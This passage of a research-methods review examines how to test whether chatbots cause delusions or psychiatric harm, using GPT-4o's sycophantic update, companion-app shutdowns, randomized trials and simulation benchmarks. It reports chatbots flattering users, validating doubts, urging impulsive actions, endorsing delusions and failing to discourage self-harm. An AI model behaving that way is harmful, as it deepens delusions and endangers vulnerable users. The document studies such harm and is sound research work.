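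To protect privacy, researchers can analyze the logs on a secure server from which they can export only summary results. The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data, will require a similar arrangement when its main research rules take effect in 2029. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality can protect identifiable research data from most court demands. It also restricts what researchers may disclose on their own initiative, so they should get written permission at enrollment to call a relative or a doctor in an emergency.

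## Model updates and withdrawals as natural experiments

When OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, users got the new version on the same day whether or not they were becoming ill. This makes the update a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their individual health.

Researchers can compare all of a chatbot's users in the weeks before and after an update, without reading anyone's conversations. About the same share of users should be in a prodrome in both periods.

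Comparing users before and after a model change is valid only if nothing else that affects mental health changed at the same time and the same kinds of people used the chatbot in both periods. The company's reasons for the change also matter. OpenAI withdrew the April update amid complaints, so if users seemed calmer in May, that could partly be because the controversy had passed.

### The history of GPT-4o

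| Date | Change to GPT-4o | Other changes to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Release | Memory feature in April, Advanced Voice Mode on July 30 |
| April 25, 2025 | Sycophantic update | Memory of all past chats for many paying users from April 10 |
| April 28–29, 2025 | Withdrawal of the update | |
| August 6–7, 2025 | Replacement by GPT-5, then return within days for paying users | Memory of recent chats for free users from June 3 |
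| February 13, 2026 | Retirement from ChatGPT | Retirement of several other models on the same day |

The April update flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among its other effects. Free users had the older version back by April 29, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

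Protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August as an optional older model (Lai, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026), but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. In February, the model left ChatGPT but stayed in the API, the channel that software developers use, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mistakenly describes this change as the end of API access.

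The memory upgrade may be the most troublesome of the other changes, because it could allow a delusion to carry over from one conversation to the next. It came only 15 days before the sycophantic update, and the first press reports of chatbot-associated delusions appeared soon after. If psychiatric admissions rose in May 2025, researchers could not tell from the dates alone which of the three was responsible.

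From August 2025 onward, GPT-4o was no longer the default, and people had to pay for it and select it. Someone who wanted a chatbot that agreed with them had a reason to choose it, which brings back confounding by indication.

### Level changes, slope changes and control series

An *interrupted time series* tests whether a series of measurements changes level or slope at a known date. A common version is the regression

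*Y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*ₜ + *β*₃*D*ₜ(*t* − *t*₀) + *β*₄*C*ₜ + error.

*Y*ₜ is the outcome in week *t*, such as the number of emergency visits for mania. The update happens in week *t*₀, and *D*ₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. *β*₁ is the trend before the update, *β*₂ is the sudden jump at the update (the level change), and *β*₃ is the change in the trend afterward (the slope change). *C*ₜ is a control series.

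Suppose a city has 40 such visits every week. After an update, the number jumps to 46 and then falls by half a visit each week until it is back to 40 after 12 weeks. The level change is 6, the slope change is −0.5, and the city has had 39 extra visits. Extending the same line to a full year would wrongly predict fewer than 40 visits from the thirteenth week on, so the researchers have to choose a suitable period or allow a second break.

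If delusions build up over months, an update might cause a gradual rise rather than a jump. Researchers should specify the pattern they expect before they see the data, as with the risk periods in a self-controlled study. They also have to allow for the tendency of busy weeks to follow one another, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow.

The control series should respond to everything that affects the outcome except the update. Visits for mania by people who don't use ChatGPT would be a good control. If those rose by 15% in the same week, from 20 to 23, then the equal percentage rise among ChatGPT users, from 40 to 46, would probably have nothing to do with the update. Visits for broken bones would be a worse control, because a newspaper story about AI psychosis might lead more people to see a psychiatrist but wouldn't affect fractures.

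*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured how positive the language in posts and comments was each day on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The score changed only slightly right after GPT-5's release, but its trend reversed, from a rise of 0.00017 a day before the release to a fall of 0.00033 a day afterward. However, the researchers sampled the forum's highest-rated and newest posts, then added others by some of the same users. Earlier months may therefore contain a larger share of popular posts than later ones, which could itself produce a trend.

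### Thirty disruptions of AI companions

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied many such events. They searched Google Play for AI apps that people could use for companionship, kept the 79 with at least a million downloads, and looked for news of changes to them since November 2022. They also searched separately for services that had closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven were shutdowns or removals of a character or model, seven limited how much people could chat, and five limited what they could chat about. Four changed the underlying model, two removed one way of reaching the chatbot, and one removed a feature.

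The team included a disruption only if it found evidence that users had reacted badly, except when users lost access completely. This excludes updates that nobody minded, so the results can't show what happens after a typical update.

Nineteen of the 30 disruptions had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to analyze. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before and 14 days after each disruption. They used software to estimate the daily share of posts and comments that showed signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. To measure grief, they used a word list that scored language for positivity and for emotional intensity, which they call *activation*. The control series came from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

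Their model is an interrupted time series with a *hierarchical Bayesian* structure. Each disruption has its own level change, *θ*ᵢ, and the model assumes that

*θ*ᵢ = *θ*₀ + (effects of the disruption's risk factors) + random variation.

*θ*₀ is the level change for a disruption with average risk factors. Because all 19 disruptions share this equation, the model pulls the estimate for a small, noisy forum toward the estimates for similar disruptions. It estimates slope changes the same way.

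| | Immediate change in an average disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds 10.1% higher | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds 5.8% higher | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds 11.5% higher | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Grief activation | 0.23 standard deviations higher | −0.13 to 0.58 |

Two of the intervals include zero. The team's rule for selecting findings allows this, because it limits only the expected share with the wrong sign, to 5%. The team reported no average jump in depression or loneliness. The odds of stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. These changes are modest. If software had flagged 2% of posts for suicidal expression before a disruption, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%.

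When a company removed or restricted something that users relied on for their relationship with the chatbot, the jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 45.6% larger than in other disruptions, and the jump in loneliness was 35.2% larger. The team rated GPT-4o's removal as this kind of loss, but not the sycophantic update, which left the same model in place. When a company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old chats, the jump in loneliness was 49.2% larger. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 19 disruptions.

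The software is a more serious problem because, as in the earlier study of Replika users, it relies on word patterns and can mistake a change of topic for distress. After a companion app closes, people write about death, loss and goodbyes, even if nobody is suicidal. The control series can't correct for this, because the film fans in it hadn't lost a companion. The people posting may also differ from those who posted before. Do and colleagues say that their results concern what communities express, not the mental health of individuals, and that other events at the same time may have contributed.

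### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing minors' access to sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for all users, and chatbots that had flirted with people the day before began answering, "let's change the subject."

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 before the update (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 afterward (0.65%). Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 blamed them on changes to Replika.

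To check whether negative posts usually rise in February, the team compared 2023 with 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after February 3, 2023, but fell by one point after the same date in 2022. It also fell by four points after a different Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it very likely that the removal of erotic role-play upset the forum's users, but the team did not report the same comparisons for posts about mental health.

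The total number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day. If ten distressed users had been reading the forum silently in January and began posting only when they had something to protest, posts about mental health problems would have increased without any change in anyone's mental health. Following the same people through both months would help, but it would still miss those who never posted. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish causation.

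They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had become cold toward them expected to mourn much more than those who imagined that it hadn't changed, with averages of 51 and 8 on a 100-point scale. Imagining that they could restore the old version lowered the first average to 39. Because the team assigned the scenarios at random, the difference is causal, but the ratings measure only what people expect to feel. In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more after an update that only improved the companion's language skills than after no change (21 versus 14).

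### Losing a chatbot is different from not having one

A study of a chatbot's withdrawal measures the effect of losing the chatbot as well as the effect of being without it. Stopping heavy drinking abruptly can cause seizures, but that doesn't mean the drinking was safe. The invented numbers below show crises per 1,000 people per month for two chatbots, one harmful and one protective.

| | Harmful chatbot | Protective chatbot |
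|---|---|---|
| People who never had it | 2 | 2 |
| People using it | 3 | 1 |
| First month after its withdrawal | 5 | 5 |
| One year after its withdrawal | 2 | 2 |

Crises increase right after the withdrawal in both cases. A study that covered only a few weeks before and after it would correctly find that taking the chatbot away did harm. A company could wrongly present this as evidence that the harmful chatbot had been good for people. A critic could wrongly take the distress as proof that the chatbot had damaged its users, even though people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

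Following people for longer would distinguish the two cases, because crises eventually fall below their earlier rate in one and rise above it in the other. But over a year, much else changes, and people may find a replacement. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed moved their companion to another company's chatbot by copying over its instructions and memories. A study would count anyone who did this as unexposed, even though much of their exposure had continued.

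The people who protest are also unlike most users. Lai collected 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, so some of the anger was about losing a tool. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 30.5% of the complaints on that forum in the week after GPT-5's release involved emotional use of ChatGPT. It cites an OpenAI study in which only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues.

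### The arrival of a new product

Researchers can learn more about exposure from a product's release than from its withdrawal, because users' reactions to a release aren't mixed with grief over losing the product. Dai and colleagues studied 137,154 posts on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then modeled each topic's share of posts as a line that could bend on the dates of 12 major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both lines bent upward on May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

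Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they note that ChatGPT's memory feature had launched in April 2024. Their method could detect a change in trend only on one of the 12 dates, so it might have attributed an effect of memory to GPT-4o. The topics also have little to do with illness, and about a fifth of the posts about therapy told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact. The study is stronger evidence of a change in how people used ChatGPT than of harm to them.

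Facebook's early expansion is a much stronger precedent. The site opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and reached other US colleges at different times over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined those dates with a national survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, by their estimate.

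Facebook reached colleges on different dates, so an economic downturn or a frightening news story would have affected students both with and without it. The survey also reached students whether or not they used the site, so it did not depend on who chose to post. Colleges that got Facebook early tended to be more selective, but a fixed difference like that cancels out. The study still relies on students' self-reports, and it estimates the effect of Facebook's arrival on a whole campus, not the effect of any one feature. ChatGPT's launch does not allow this comparison between colleges, because students could sign up on the same day wherever they studied.

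### Why regional statistics could miss the harm

A region with about ten million adults would have about 225 first psychotic episodes a month at the rate Jongsma and colleagues estimated. If episodes occur independently, the monthly number has a standard deviation of √225, or 15, so about 95% of months would have between 195 and 255. Suppose an update reaches 10% of the adults and raises their risk by half. The expected number of extra episodes in a month is

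225 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 11.

A month with 236 episodes would look ordinary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 14 months of data from the region after the update, even if they knew the earlier rate exactly and nothing else changed. If the monthly numbers varied more than chance predicts, with a standard deviation of 20, they would need about 25 months. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o after 15 months, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o during that time.

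The sycophantic update lasted about three days, so at the same incidence and with the same effect, it would have caused about one extra episode in the region, unless its effects continued after the withdrawal. GPT-4o's final retirement would be even harder to study this way. If all ten million adults used ChatGPT and 0.1% of them still chose GPT-4o, those 10,000 people would together have fewer than three first episodes a year. Regional records that show no change after either date are therefore very weak evidence that GPT-4o was safe.

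More common outcomes are easier to study. If the region had 2,500 emergency visits for mental illness a month, the standard deviation would be 50, and the same 5% increase would add 125 visits. But emergency visits also vary with the seasons and with access to other care, so researchers would need a good control series.

Knowing who received the update helps even more. Chatbot companies record this, but it isn't included in regional statistics. The exposed 10% would normally have 22 or 23 first episodes a month, and an increase to 34 stands out much more than an increase from 225 to 236 in the whole population. If the exposed and unexposed people were otherwise alike, about two months of data would be enough to detect the increase.

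### Staged rollouts and past A/B tests

Companies often release a change to some users before others. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025), the upgrade went to paying users in most of the world on April 10, 2025, but not in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland. Researchers could compare the change in admissions among paying users in the United States and Britain. Both groups also received the sycophantic update, so its average effect would cancel out if it was the same in both countries. But if the sycophantic update was more harmful when combined with memory, the comparison would include that extra harm.

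A later update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) records that free users began to get a more limited version of the longer-term memory feature on June 3. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that it was on by default in most regions for people who already had memory enabled, while users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland first saw a prompt. People who accepted the prompt may differ from those who declined it, so researchers should compare everyone who received the prompt with everyone who got the feature automatically. Some staged changes are useless for research because the stages are too close together. For example, free users lost the sycophantic version of ChatGPT only hours before paying users did.

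A company could make any rollout far more informative by choosing at random which accounts get the change each week. Companies already do something similar in *A/B tests*, which randomly give some users one version of a product and other users another. OpenAI says it ran small A/B tests of the sycophantic update before the release, and that the people who tried it seemed to like it. Whatever the ethics of such tests, these users have already been exposed. If the company kept a record of which account had which version, researchers could still find out whether one group later had more psychiatric admissions.

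Researchers would need the version assigned to each account, the dates of the test, and each person's later health records, but not transcripts. As in the emulated trial, they should keep people who stopped using the chatbot in their original group.

The main difficulty is again the number of people needed. The one-year emulated trial needed about 295,000 people in each group to detect a 50% increase in first psychotic episodes. A one-month test, with follow-up only during that month, would need about 3.5 million in each group. That is less than half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but few places have health records that cover so many people. In a country with four million users, a test that put 1% of them in each group would have 40,000 people per group, and about one of those 40,000 would normally have a first episode in a month.

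Pooling about 90 tests of that size would be enough, provided that each compared a more validating version with a less validating one and the differences were similar. Studying a more common outcome would also help. If 1% of users had an emergency visit for mental illness each year, a one-month test would need only about 94,000 people in each group to detect a 50% increase.

Researchers should choose which tests to analyze by how much the versions differed in validation, before anyone looks at the health outcomes. If a company analyzed 100 tests of changes that had no effect on health, about five would, by chance, appear to have one at the usual 5% threshold.

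If a past test gave people different versions of a chatbot for two weeks and then gave everyone the same one, following them for a year would show the lasting effect of those two weeks, not the effect of using a validating chatbot for a year. Some people also have several accounts or use another company's chatbot, which would make the groups more alike and could hide some of the harm.

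## Randomized trials and simulations that avoid the suspected harm

Ethics boards have good reason to refuse a trial that gives a delusion-affirming chatbot to people with a history of psychosis, but they can approve other randomized trials. Researchers can pay some users to stop using chatbots, add a safeguard to some users' chatbots, or assign people to ordinary versions under supervision. Random assignment should make even undetected early symptoms of psychosis about equally common in each group.

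### Paying people to give up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control, one day. Compared with the control group, people who abstained for 14 days became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (*p* = 0.03), saw other people in person more often and felt more supported. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The 14-day group's emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

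The effect on loneliness is small and imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. The team chose its sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates of that effect tend to be too large.

To be eligible, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last requirement probably excluded many of the people who matter most for research on delusions, because someone who regards ChatGPT as a divine mentor is unlikely to give it up for that amount.

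A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports for other chatbots used on a phone. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group complied fully. The bonus for complying was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the control group. Participants also knew how long they had abstained, so the money or their own expectations could have affected their answers.

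More people dropped out of the control group, where 74% completed the last survey of the trial period, compared with 86% in the 14-day group. The trial underestimated the benefit of abstaining if the loneliest people in the control group were the most likely to leave, and overestimated it if the least lonely were. An analysis that weighted participants to account for dropout gave similar results, though unmeasured differences could remain.

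The trial provides little evidence about delusions, which the team didn't measure. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so abstaining mainly meant losing help with work and everyday questions. At the incidence Jongsma and colleagues estimated, 625 people would have about 0.006 first psychotic episodes in two weeks, or one in every 157 trials of this size. The trial also measured the effect of losing a chatbot, which can differ from the effect of never having had one.

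### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab tested an old model and is now mostly of historical interest, but its results are easy to misread. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Phang and colleagues report that the team recruited 2,539 people with a promise of $100. The analysis covers the 981 who finished.

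Because the team assigned the type of chatbot at random, it could show that voice made people use the chatbot longer. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. After adjustment for time spent, people in both voice groups also ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. That adjustment could bias the comparison, because the assigned mode affected how much time people spent.

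Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding is correlational even though the trial was randomized, because participants decided how long to talk. The analysis accounted for loneliness at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week.

"Heavy use" was also much lighter than in the reported cases. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while the Manhattan accountant spent up to 16 hours. Participants on average became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the change could have been seasonal.

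### Assigning people to warmer or more agreeable models

Two later trials varied the model's behavior directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a personal relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. Multiplying the vector by values from −1 to +1 produced five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to warm and personal. Steering also kept each version's behavior stable. When simulated users told a steered model to behave differently, it barely changed, whereas models given their personality through written instructions changed a lot.

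The team assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points out of 100, and increased the intention to seek AI companionship by about as much. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

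The result most relevant to delusions is that the warmer versions raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100. The belief that AI is conscious was also the most common theme in the accounts from the Human Line Project. Most trial participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and a 5-point shift is not a delusion, but it is randomized evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe about it. Warmth may not have caused the shift, because steering the model toward relationships also made it more sycophantic.

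Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy itself in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Ordinary models lean toward agreement, so for the neutral version, a model removed validating language from each reply in a second step.

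People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The three versions had similar effects on emotional well-being. The sycophantic chatbot also left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, which is some evidence against the idea that agreement strengthens conviction. But those views were about dilemmas such as whether to end a friendship, and people may respond differently when a chatbot agrees with a delusion, such as that their neighbors are spying on them.

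Stanford's ethics board approved this trial, even though the researchers chose situations in which uncritical validation could do real harm, such as neglecting sleep. The danger was limited because participants came from the general population, each session ended after at most 20 turns, and the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, every conversation had a button for reporting harm and ending the session, and participants used it only for technical problems.

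Neither trial could rule out rare harm. If one person in 500 had deteriorated by five standard deviations, the average would have changed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 people would include one or two such users.

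### Adding a safeguard

A trial could study relapse without making anyone's chatbot more validating. Researchers could enroll stable adults with a history of psychosis who already use a chatbot every week, and randomly give half of them a version that questions implausible beliefs. The others would keep their current chatbot. If that chatbot is validating, the trial would estimate the effect of replacing it with a questioning one, which is the difference the prohibited trial would have measured. The estimate would apply only to people who have already been using the validating chatbot, some of whom may already have been harmed by it.

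The number of participants is manageable because relapses are much more common than first episodes. If the safeguard reduced relapses over six months from 60 per 1,000 people to 40, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The emulated trial of first episodes needed about 295,000.

Withholding the safeguard from the control group may be acceptable because experts could reasonably disagree about whether it would help. People who feel contradicted might switch to a more flattering chatbot. If the safeguard works, the researchers should offer it to everyone afterward.

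Researchers could also randomly assign each person to one of two ordinary commercial models. This design becomes hard to defend once tests suggest that one of them endorses delusions much more often. A better design would enroll people who already use that model and help a randomly chosen half switch to the other.

### Randomizing an offer

Many people would refuse to let researchers choose their chatbot. In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomize an offer, such as a usage limit or a reality-checking mode, that participants are free to accept or ignore. The offer serves as an instrument because it changes how many people use the limit or mode, and who receives it is unrelated to their health.

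In a hypothetical trial, researchers offer a reality-checking mode to 10,000 people with a history of psychosis. Another 10,000 people with such a history aren't offered the mode but can still find it in the settings. The table shows relapses over six months.

| | People in each group | Relapses with the offer | Relapses without the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the mode only if offered it | 3,000 | 120 | 180 |
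| Would use it either way | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Would not use it either way | 6,000 | 270 | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 470 | 530 |

Researchers cannot tell which row most people belong to. They see only that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second used the mode, and that 4.7% and 5.3% relapsed. The effect on people who use the mode because of the offer is the ratio of the two differences:

(4.7% − 5.3%) / (40% − 10%) = −0.6 / 30 = −2 percentage points.

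This matches the first row, where the mode lowers the risk from 6% to 4%. Comparing users with nonusers would have wrongly suggested that the mode was harmful, because people at high risk were more likely to turn it on. Among people who received the offer, 5.0% of those who used the mode relapsed, compared with 4.5% of those who didn't.

The ratio is correct only if the offer is random, changes how many people use the mode, and affects relapse only through use of the mode. A message warning that chatbots can reinforce delusions might break the last condition by leading someone to call their psychiatrist without turning on the mode. The offer also must not cause anyone to reject the mode who would otherwise have used it. A suspicious user might have turned on the mode if he had found it himself, but reject it when the company recommends it. If many users are like him, the ratio no longer gives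 the effect on those who accept because of the offer.

The result also does not apply to people who would refuse the mode, and they may be the most convinced of their delusions. Few people may want such a mode. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of their chatbot, 54.6% preferred to keep using the sycophantic one. If few people respond to an offer, the trial has to be much larger. The invented trial would need about 21,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.7% and 5.3%.

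The same calculation can correct for people who don't follow instructions. In the deactivation trial, dividing the 0.10 reduction in loneliness by the 81% who complied gives a reduction of about 0.12 for people who abstained for the full two weeks. But this assumes that partial abstinence had no effect, which is unlikely for someone who abstained for twelve days.

A company could easily run such a trial as an A/B test. Phang and colleagues, four of whom worked at OpenAI, believe users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it. By that standard, the company would have to ask for consent before randomizing the offer, in a way that doesn't persuade the control group to turn on the mode.

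### Testing models without people

Simulations let researchers test how a chatbot responds to delusions without endangering anyone. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four models never treated his messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant began to do so on the seventh day, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. The script was fixed, so his illness progressed the same way whatever the models told him.

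*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) offers a more realistic test by using real conversations. It draws 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, taken from logs Moore's team had studied earlier. For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion. The test discards the new reply and returns to the original conversation for the next message.

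The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviors in 86% of the replies tested for them. GPT-4o did so in 50% when the team reran it, and GPT-5.4 in 16%. The 86% figure is not a fair baseline because the researchers had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and because the rerun lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o is fairer and still suggests a large improvement, though newer and larger models were not always better. Long conversations were riskier. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% when the test included 350 earlier messages.

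In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated the user as well. They gave a language model five posts by a real Reddit user and told it to imitate that person in a conversation with a chatbot. Some of the Reddit users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, while others had never posted about mental health. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. Over 34 turns, the score tended to rise for simulated users based on the first group and fall for those based on the second.

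Because both groups talked to the same chatbots, this does not show that the chatbots caused the rise. The simulated users might have drifted toward more extreme language with any partner, or they might have been imitating people who wrote about such experiences. The safeguard test is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot's behavior did affect the simulated user's language. When the researchers showed the chatbot the user's score at each turn, the score fell over the conversation instead of rising. But the simulated user was another language model and had no beliefs to change. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims and describe the simulations as stress tests.

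### From bad replies to human harm

To conclude from these tests that one chatbot is more dangerous than another, researchers must also assume that the replies a test counts as bad make real users more likely to develop a delusion, become more convinced of one, or have a crisis.

The premise is plausible. Kirk and colleagues showed that a model's behavior can change people's beliefs about AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme. But the participants in these experiments were not selected for psychosis, and the changes in belief were not delusions.

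The tests may count the wrong behaviors. Morrin and colleagues point out that most tests of chatbots in mental health do not draw on data about real-world harm. *DelusionEval* does, but its list of behaviors comes only from harmed users' logs, so some may be just as common in harmless conversations.

Users also react to what a chatbot tells them. A model that firmly rejects every strange idea could score very well and still do harm if ill people leave it for a more agreeable one. A gentler model might endorse a few more doubtful statements but persuade more people to sleep or call a doctor. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not mean a model is clinically safe.

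In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predicted death. A randomized trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Similarly, a chatbot's validating replies could predict a crisis, but reducing them might not prevent one.

The safeguard trial could test the premise directly if researchers scored both versions of the chatbot beforehand, then checked whether people assigned to the better-scoring version had fewer relapses. Until someone does this, the scores are most useful for choosing which safeguards to try in people and for checking that two models differ before anyone compares their users' health.
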